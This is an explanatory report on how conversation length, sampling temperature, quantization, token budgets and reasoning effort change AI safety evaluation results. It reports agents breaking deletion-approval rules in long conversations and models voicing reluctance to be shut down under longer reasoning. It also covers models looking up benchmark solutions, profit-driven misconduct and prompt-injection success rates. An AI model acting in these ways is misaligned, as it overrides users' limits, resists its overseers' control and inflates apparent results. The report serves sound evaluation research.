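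Models can also stop following rules when nobody is pressing them to break any. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a list of formatting rules early in a routine software investigation and checked compliance at six points. Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% of runs at turn 5 to 53% at turn 10, 37% at turn 13, 33% at turn 16, 27% at turn 20 and 20% at turn 25. These figures are imprecise, with only 30 runs at each point, but the decline looks more gradual than abrupt.

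The same model included a required incident number in every reply at every depth. A company that monitored only for required content would have missed that its agent broke a prohibition in most runs. Google's Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke a rule at any depth, so the decline is not inevitable. Gamage chose formatting rules because a program can check them exactly. Compliance with prohibitions that have safety consequences may decline at a different rate.

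*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules of that kind on newer models. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. After some harmless conversation, the user asks the agent to resume the job. The researchers varied the length of the conversation and whether the user repeated the rule when resuming. They ran 103 scenarios five times each and counted how often the agent completed the task while breaking the rule.

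| Model | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |

For GPT-5.5, neither a long history nor an unrepeated rule raised the failure rate on its own, but the two together raised it about twelvefold. Testers who change one setting at a time miss this kind of interaction. The long histories ran for 56 to 160 turns but held only about 6,000 tokens, less than 1% of a million-token context window. A tester who chose lengths by token count alone could easily class them as short. Because Shen and colleagues used only two lengths, their results cannot show whether the failure rate jumped at some point or climbed steadily.

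Some of the newest models also do worse after the first reply. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, for harmful social behaviour such as flattery and failing to disclose that they are AI. Violations were more common in conversations of two to five turns than in replies to opening messages. The difference may not be due to length alone, because the researchers had picked longer conversations in which ChatGPT's first violation came after its opening reply.

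### Long conversations in deployed products

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. The statement did not include a failure rate or the conversation length at which the problem begins.

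In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI reported results on a test built from long conversations about self-harm and suicide, which it had selected as likely to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on this test, and the October version of GPT-5 remained more reliable than its predecessor as conversations grew longer. Because the cases were deliberately difficult, the failure rate on this test does not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

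In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported further progress on long conversations in which the risk becomes clear only gradually. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also did not break the results down by conversation length, so outsiders cannot tell whether the updates removed a weak region or moved it to longer conversations.

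Deployed products also use separate classifiers to catch unsafe content, and these detect less of it in long contexts. *LongGuard* (2026) measured how much unsafe content such classifiers detect as the text around it grows from 250 to 32,000 tokens. Detection fell at every step, and the total drop averaged about 50 percentage points. The main cause was dilution by harmless text. With harmless filler, detection fell from 76% to 25%, but when the researchers repeated the unsafe passage to fill the space, it fell only from about 85% to 68%. A safety test that uses such a classifier to judge replies, and gives it the whole context, may miss more unsafe replies as the context grows, so the measured failure rate could stay flat while the true rate rises.

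Agents that work alone for hours or days extend the range of lengths much further. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model, built for long-running tasks, that behaved in unwanted ways the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. OpenAI now recommends that evaluations match the length of real deployments, which can last weeks for these agents.

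## How much does sampling temperature change safety results?

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changes the average failure rate of most tested models by only a few percentage points, and in some models the rate falls. Results for individual prompts change much more, because a model that always refuses a request at temperature 0 may sometimes comply at temperature 1. Researchers have found sharper changes from varying settings that few testers control, such as the numerical precision used to run the model.

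### Why averages hide changes in individual prompts

For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models with public weights. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the software's random draws, so a new seed gives another sample from the same probabilities. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

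Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 replies. Larsen also gave each prompt a stability score, the share of its replies that received its most common label. The table compares only replies at the same temperature and averages the results over the four models.

| Temperature | Prompts with mixed labels in five runs | Mean stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 0.977 |
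| 0.3 | 13.9% | 0.959 |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 0.950 |
| 1 | 19.4% | 0.942 |

The share of prompts with mixed labels more than doubled, but mean stability fell by only 0.035 because most prompts kept one label and scored a perfect 1. At temperature 1, the 19.4% of prompts with mixed labels caused the whole 0.058 shortfall from 1, so they averaged about 0.7, or three to four matching labels out of five. Prompts with mixed labels at temperature 0 also averaged about 0.7. The higher temperature therefore produced mixed labels on more prompts, but the amount of disagreement within those prompts was about the same as at temperature 0.

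A single reply also usually agrees with the majority. For Llama 3.1 8B, one reply's label matched the most common of its prompt's 20 labels 92.5% of the time. When Larsen compared only replies at the same temperature, the figure was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. But the share of prompts with mixed labels grows with the number of runs. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, the chance of seeing both outcomes is 23% in five runs and 64% in 20.

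The softmax formula shows how prompts can change while the average stays still. Suppose that only two tokens can open a reply, one that starts a refusal and one that starts compliance, and that the refusal token's score is higher by $d$. The probability of compliance at temperature $T$ is then

$$P_T(\text{comply}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{d/T}}.$$

| Lead of the refusal token, $d$ | $T = 0$ | $T = 0.3$ | $T = 0.7$ | $T = 1$ |
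|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (clear refusal) | 0% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 (leans towards refusal) | 0% | 15.9% | 32.9% | 37.8% |
| −0.5 (leans towards compliance) | 100% | 84.1% | 67.1% | 62.2% |

A higher temperature moves the compliance rates of borderline prompts towards 50% from both sides, so the changes cancel out in the average. In a hypothetical test with 90 clear refusals and five borderline prompts on each side of 50%, the average compliance rate would rise only from 5.0% at temperature 0 to 5.6% at temperature 1. But at temperature 1, about 12 of the 100 prompts would produce both refusals and compliant answers in five runs.

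Responses to borderline prompts also change fastest close to temperature 0. If refusal leads by only 0.01, the probability of compliance rises from 0 at temperature 0 to 27% at temperature 0.01. Larsen's results are consistent with this, since the share of prompts with mixed labels rose by 6.1 percentage points between temperatures 0 and 0.3, but by only 2.6 between 0.7 and 1. Greedy decoding, the usual choice in academic tests, therefore poorly predicts how models respond to borderline prompts at even slightly higher temperatures.

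Real replies have many tokens, but the opening words often determine whether the model refuses. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5 answered one set of harmful prompts under greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I".

Some of the instability that Larsen measured has little to do with danger. Copyright requests were by far the least stable category, with 89.3% of them below the threshold for stable behaviour. People disagree about whether reproducing a copyrighted passage is harmful. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm fell below the threshold. Much of the instability also involved partial compliance. The average share of prompts with mixed labels falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial compliance is counted as refusal, and to 17.8% if it is counted as full compliance.

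The judge also added noise. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same reply all five times to 154 prompts, but for nine of those prompts the judge did not give the identical replies the same label.

Raising the temperature can make replies more or less harmful on average. In Larsen's experiment, full compliance was rarest at temperature 1 (3.0% of replies), possibly because some replies were less coherent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures 0 and 0.7 and reports a higher average harmfulness score at 0.7 for every Llama-based model, but no visible effect for Mistral-based ones. A tester therefore can't assume that a higher or lower temperature is the cautious choice for a new model.

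### What a hundred runs show that three do not

If the danger comes from individual prompts, testers need to run each one many times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) did this with four models and about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. With three runs per prompt at temperature 0, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 runs, failures appeared in many more categories, and models with similar scores after three runs sometimes had quite different failure rates.

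Sampling error helps to explain why Broadwater's estimates settled only after about 20 to 50 runs. If a prompt fails 10% of the time, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 17 percentage points after three runs, 6.7 after 20, 4.2 after 50 and 3.0 after 100.

Broadwater also compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Average failure rates stayed about the same for GPT-4o, Gemma 3N E4B and Qwen 2.5 7B. GPT-OSS 20B's rate fell from about 8% to about 3%, which looks as if a higher temperature made the model safer.

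Most of that fall came from a drop in gibberish, which Broadwater counted as a failure. At temperature 0, 6.1% of GPT-OSS's replies were gibberish, and only 1.7% were harmful or otherwise failed to refuse. Even if that 1.7% had fallen to zero at temperature 0.8, the drop in gibberish must have accounted for at least three of the five points. A tester who counted only harmful content could have seen almost no change.

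A persistent user can also repeat a request. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$, so a 1% failure rate gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, at a standard temperature, unmodified harmful prompts rarely succeeded on a single attempt but were much more likely to succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Every request received at least one reply without a listed refusal phrase, but this keyword measure overstates the danger because incoherent replies can also lack those phrases. Other judges gave much lower success rates.

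Larsen estimated how many attempts a user would need to get a model to fully comply with a request. The median was two among the 454 combinations of prompt and model in which at least one of the 20 replies fully complied. Those were only 13% of all combinations, so repetition was much less likely to work for most of the requests in this test.

### Temperature combined with quantization

People who run models on their own hardware often quantize the weights and may also raise the temperature, so the two settings could interact. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. The study ran 161 configurations, with about 2,000 replies in each, and used six models as judges.

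Higher temperatures changed average attack success only modestly but made decisions much less consistent in vulnerable models, where a measure of instability reached 53.0% at temperature 1. Lowering numerical precision from 16 to 4 bits left attack success unchanged or reduced it in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

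Lowering precision and raising temperature did not generally amplify each other's effects. Prasad and Pal's interaction index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, and most values were sub-additive, meaning that the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For example, if lower precision alone added 4 points to attack success and a higher temperature alone added 3, the two together would add less than 7. Testing these two settings one at a time would therefore usually not have missed a much worse combination, unlike with the long histories and unrepeated rules that Shen and colleagues tested.

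Quantization can also change many individual results without changing the average much. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 8-bit and 4-bit copies, using greedy decoding throughout. The main test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and measured how often the model continued with harmful content. For Llama-3.2-3B, switching to the 8-bit copy changed the label on 10.1% of 562 prompts, or about 32 replies from harmful to safe and 25 from safe to harmful. The harmful rate therefore fell by only 1.2 points.

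Some 4-bit copies did change the average, but in opposite directions. In the same test, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful responses rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. On jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

Kaya then scaled the rounding error up and down. Behaviour changed almost linearly with the error, and half the error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points. Another common 4-bit format, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, produced no such change in either model, so an evaluator who records only "4-bit" leaves out a detail that can change the result by ten points.

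Compressing a different part of the system may produce a steeper change. While a model writes, the server stores results computed for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which many servers also quantize. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models on 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. An operator who checked only text quality would probably have noticed nothing. The precision at which refusals collapsed also varied by four bits between model families, so a precision that is safe for one family could be unsafe for another.

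### Is there a critical temperature?

Temperature in language models takes its name and formula from physics, where heating a material can abruptly change its state. For example, a magnet loses its magnetism at a critical temperature. If generated text had a similar phase transition, testers would know where to look for an abrupt change in safety results.

Several researchers report a phase transition as temperature rises. Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes continue Wikipedia text for 1,024 tokens at different temperatures. They calculated an "energy" from the vectors that represent the tokens, which is lower for text whose words are more closely related. At every model size, the output resembled human language up to a temperature of about 1.2 and was nonsense above it. They report that the energy changed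 continuously at that point, without a jump, as it does when a magnet loses its magnetism.

*Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) describes two more reports. Bahamondes found that GPT-2's output began to behave deterministically at a temperature of about 0.1. Nakaishi and colleagues found a boundary in GPT-2 and Pythia between repetitive text at low temperatures and incoherent text at high ones. These researchers measured different statistics in different models, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but the results don't give testers a single temperature to check.

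Kühn and Rosenow are more cautious. Strictly, a critical point requires behaviour that becomes singular as a system grows infinitely large, and every experiment uses text of finite length. They also question one of the usual signs of a critical point, a correlation between words that decays as a power law, $r^{-\alpha}$, with the distance $r$ between them. In many physical systems, correlations follow a power law only at the critical temperature, levelling off on one side of it and decaying exponentially on the other. Correlations in natural language also roughly follow a power law, which has led some researchers to suspect that models write natural text because they operate near a critical temperature.

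To test this idea, Kühn and Rosenow built an artificial language in which every sentence is generated from a branching tree. They could calculate the exact probability of each next token, so imperfect training could not affect the result. The power law held across the temperatures they tried, and they saw no sign of a transition at the lengths they could simulate.

The tree explains why. In a tree with two branches at each node, words $r$ places apart typically share an ancestor about $\log_2 r$ levels up. If the link between them halves with each level, its strength is

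$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\log_2 r} = \frac{1}{r},$$

which is a power law. Changing the temperature changes how much the link weakens per level, and therefore the exponent, but the power law remains. Trained models may still have critical temperatures for other reasons, since the artificial language leaves out everything that a neural network adds. But a power law alone is weak evidence of one.

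Even a real transition in text statistics might not affect safety. None of these researchers measured refusals. Their statistics describe long stretches of text, whereas a refusal often depends on the first few tokens. Text can also become nonsense without becoming dangerous. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports that among prompts that had received harmless answers under greedy decoding, only 0.72–1.40% of replies were harmful at temperature 2, which is well above the transition that Sun and Haghighat found.

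Prompts that the model had refused are a greater concern. At temperature 2, 43% of replies to them departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched a known refusal. Many of these may have been too incoherent to help anyone. If the judge counts gibberish as failure, as Broadwater's did, the measured failure rate could rise steeply as the text becomes less coherent, while the rate of usable harmful replies stays flat or falls.

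### Settings inside the serving software

The software a company uses to run a model also affects sampling in ways users never see. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025. One affected the step that picks each token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations this method returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token.

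The batch size is the number of requests that the server processes together, so it can depend on what other customers are doing. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had enabled debugging tools. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for tokens that went missing at temperature zero, which unintentionally hid the deeper problem. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause.

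Anthropic reported a loss of quality, not a rise in harmful replies, but such a bug could also affect safety. In the earlier example, a reply at temperature 1 opens with "Sorry" 66.5% of the time, "Well" 24.5% and "Sure" 9.0%. If the software drops "Sorry", the probability of "Sure" triples to 27%. A tester would see a sharp change in results between two batch sizes without having changed any setting.

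Another of the bugs sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a context window of a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. After Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, that rose to 16% in the worst hour. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

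Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the bugs. The company wrote that they "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for selecting tokens and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

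Safety evaluations may be the wrong tool for finding such faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one piece of software at a time. A test that the most likely token stays on the list of candidates would need no harmful prompts or judge.

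Outside testers usually cannot check the serving software. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a study of how to allocate repeated runs, acknowledges in its appendix that it did not record the provider's quantization or hardware. Anyone who repeats the experiment and gets a different failure rate will not know whether the model or the server changed.

### Which commercial models still accept a temperature?

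Users of the leading commercial models have largely lost control of temperature. Anthropic still restricts temperature in its latest models, and developers should also leave out two related sampling settings, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Google has deprecated the same three settings for Gemini, according to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach.

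APIYI, a reseller of access to AI models, found that the official services for GPT-6 Astra reject any request that sets a temperature. An unofficial channel accepted the setting but ignored it. A tester using that channel could try ten temperatures, get similar failure rates and wrongly conclude that temperature doesn't affect the model's safety.

Some OpenAI models that otherwise reject a temperature setting have accepted one when reasoning is off. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI offers the same effort level for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, so Terra may accept a temperature too. Comparing temperatures this way would test the model without its reasoning, which is not how most people use it.

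Users can still fully adjust models with public weights, because they control the software. Most of the temperature experiments used small models of this kind, and the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models. Outsiders can still run each prompt many times on those commercial models at the temperature the provider has chosen, but they cannot find out what would happen at a different one.

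## How much do results depend on elicitation effort?

Depending on the test and the model, a larger token budget can raise a model's average score on a hard capability test by more than ten percentage points or barely change it. Average scores usually rise smoothly with the budget, but a model can go from never solving an individual task to solving it routinely within a narrow range of budgets. More reasoning has also made some models safer and others less safe, and in two experiments most of the change in behaviour came between neighbouring effort levels.

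### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Their main experiment gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model attempted each task ten times, five times with feedback on whether each answer it submitted was right and five without. The researchers added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. These were a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string, and The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.

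The table shows how much the average score rose with a larger budget than usual. Where published budgets vary, the table lists the largest.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
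| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are imprecise, with a reported spread of more than ten points either way. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is small partly because its usual budget was already more than half the extended one. HealthBench, whose budget grew more than 600-fold, is a better example of a test where extra tokens do not help.

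On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues set a low bar, counting a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or only 0.3 points over the last doubling. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, the oldest at a low score and the newest at a high one. AISI's earlier study of seven models, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found no plateau.

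Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A budget large enough for one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next.

### Models that waste their extra tokens

National institutes that tested models together found almost no benefit from extra tokens. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) describes their tests of two unnamed models with public weights on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Cybench and the easier Intercode. The institutes gave each model ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied one setting at a time.

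Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate. The transcripts suggest that the extra tokens didn't help because Model E was often repeating itself. In 55.3% of its runs, its reasoning hardly changed from one step to the next, and in 28.9% it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. Model F tended to give up well before the limit.

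Some tasks may also have been unsolvable at any budget. An automated scan of the Intercode transcripts flagged failed internet access on almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks. So a plateau can come from a fault in the test as well as a limit in the model.

The choice of models probably explains much of the difference between the joint exercise's results and those of McFadyen and colleagues. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many older models levelled off quickly, but models released since November 2025 can benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The joint exercise also stopped at 5 million tokens, so it could not have detected gains that appear only at 50 million. But both of its models reached diminishing returns before 1 million, so they would probably not have improved much with more tokens.

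### How a smooth average can hide sudden changes

To draw a curve of performance against budget, McFadyen and colleagues did not have to repeat every task at every budget. They ran each task once with a large budget, five times over in each condition, and recorded when the model first reached its best score. For run $i$, let $s_i$ be that score, which on most benchmarks is 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The curve for one run is

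$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < \kappa_i \\ s_i & \text{if } t \ge \kappa_i \end{cases}$$

and the curve for a whole benchmark is the average over all $N$ runs:

$$S_{\text{agg}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t).$$

In every successful run, the score jumps from 0 to its final value in a single step. The average looks smooth because it combines hundreds of these jumps at different budgets.

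Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a model solves a task if and only if it has enough tokens. The first task needs 100,000 tokens and each later task needs twice as many as the one before, so the tenth needs 51.2 million.

| Budget (tokens) | Tasks solved | Average score | Success on task 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 800,000 | 4 | 40% | 0% |
| 6.4 million | 7 | 70% | 0% |
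| 12.8 million | 8 | 80% | 100% |
| 51.2 million | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Each doubling of the budget adds ten points to the average. AISI describes a similar pattern in its own cyber tasks, where each doubling raised the success rate by a roughly constant amount. If task 8 were the only dangerous one, an evaluator who stopped at 6.4 million tokens would record no successes on it, yet the model would succeed every time with twice the budget. The evaluator could not predict this jump from the average, which rises by the same ten points at every doubling.

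The same average curve could also appear if no task had a threshold and the model's chance of success on every task rose gradually, from 10% at 100,000 tokens to 100% at 51.2 million. Repeated runs can distinguish the two cases. At 6.4 million tokens, a model with thresholds would solve seven of the ten tasks every time and the other three never, while a model without thresholds would solve each task about 70% of the time.

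Real models seem to fall in between. In the joint exercise, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of Intercode tasks, and Model E did so for 49%. The remaining tasks had the same outcome on all ten attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* attributes the smooth curves to tasks having different requirements, so each larger budget lets models solve more of them. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million.

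Evaluators may be able to estimate roughly where a threshold lies from how long a task takes a skilled person. AISI compared that time with the fewest tokens any model needed for the task, and found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI has checked this only for cyber and software tasks, and individual tasks varied considerably around the trend.

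However, a single run at each setting is not enough to show a threshold. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different levels of reasoning effort. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from "high" to "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved at "high". They had run each task only once per level, and in a follow-up with four runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

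Another limitation of cumulative curves is that they can never fall, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Cumulative scoring is more appropriate for a hacker, who can keep anything that works, than for a patient who reads only the final answer.

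More thinking can turn right answers into wrong ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500, a much finer grid than most. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This happened at smaller budgets for easier problems, so no single budget was best for all problems.

### When is a new ability a safety failure?

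McFadyen and colleagues measured capability, not failure rates. Solving a capture-the-flag task in a test harms nobody. A new ability adds to the failure rate only if the model also accepts a harmful request or takes a harmful action that nobody requested.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the model refused 99% of requests to carry out real attacks, regardless of token budget, its rate of completed attacks would rise from 0.05% to 0.3%. If it never refused, the rate would rise from 5% to 30%. The same gain in ability could therefore be nearly harmless in one model and serious in another, or in the same model after someone finds a jailbreak.

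A model's abilities can also matter before anyone misuses them, because companies use them to decide which safeguards to apply. GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under OpenAI's safety framework, which requires safeguards at that level even for internal use. If evaluators use too small a budget and place a model below the threshold, the company may release it without the protections its own rules require, which is a serious evaluation failure even if the model has done nothing unsafe.

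Ordinary attackers can afford these budgets. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing is more expensive because evaluators need to run many tasks several times each, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

### One long attempt or many short ones

An attacker with 50 million tokens could also divide them into 25 attempts of 2 million. Whether this helps depends on how the 5% average success rate is spread across tasks. If every task has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, 25 attempts give about a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for a single long run in AISI's example. If instead the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, 25 attempts will still solve only 5% of tasks.

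McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total token budget, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens across ten runs raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the rate rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse. Ten runs began to outperform one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, where each attempt needs more work. The best number of attempts therefore depends on the budget, and an evaluator who varies only one of the two may miss the combination that works best.

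Results also depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers within a run added 25.2 points when it learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it did not. Hackers often get this kind of feedback because they can see whether an attack has worked.

Repeated attempts also change the results of direct safety tests. OpenAI reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, for agents exposed to hidden instructions meant to redirect them towards harmful actions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt on Astra had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 0.6%, and a test with one attempt per scenario could make the model look almost immune. In practice, some scenarios are probably much more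 vulnerable than others.

### Does more reasoning change conduct?

McFadyen and colleagues kept reasoning effort high throughout their main experiment, so it does not show how a model's behaviour varies with effort. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one task, they described two objects, added irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked the model to count the objects. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as it reasoned for longer.

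They also tested 15 sets of safety-related questions. One, called Survival Instinct, asked models whether they would accept being turned off. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time without extended reasoning and 47% of the time with the most reasoning. With more reasoning, the rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%, while DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71–72%. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about its survival. With a large reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to be turned off, though it also questioned whether that reluctance was real.

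This is weak evidence that longer reasoning makes models dangerous. The questions were multiple-choice, and a stated preference may not predict what a model would do if it could prevent a shutdown. Only Sonnet 4 showed a consistent decline on Survival Instinct, and results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. The questions about whether models would accept changes to their goals or training may be more relevant to cliffs. On these, several models gave fewer safe answers as soon as reasoning was switched on, but further reasoning made little difference. A tester who compared only short and long reasoning would have missed that change.

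Later studies have found that more effort can also improve safety. On the scattered harmful requests that Fu and colleagues used, one of OpenAI's GPT-oss models responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. More than two-thirds of the improvement came between low and medium, although going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

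*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) measured how much an instruction to pursue profit shifted models' decisions towards misconduct. For o4-mini, the shift was about 20 percentage points at both low and default reasoning effort, but only 3 at high effort. A tester who compared only low and default would have concluded that effort made no difference. Models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment did so at every effort level. These results are preliminary, with ten trials per condition.

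In other comparisons, the effect of more effort or reasoning varied by model, even within one model family. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave models the same 285 dilemmas at different effort levels and measured how often they put protecting one party ahead of comparing the physical consequences. More effort made this less common in several models but not all. In *SafeRBench* (2025), turning reasoning on increased risk in the smallest and largest Qwen-3 models but reduced it in mid-sized ones.

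Higher effort can also make an agent more likely to look up answers. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, where the software's version history sometimes contained the official solution. The model read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and blocked most internet access, it still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh. Its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so part of its apparent ability had come from looking up solutions. This shortcut is fairly harmless, but a model that searches harder for shortcuts may also be more likely to find one it is not authorised to take.

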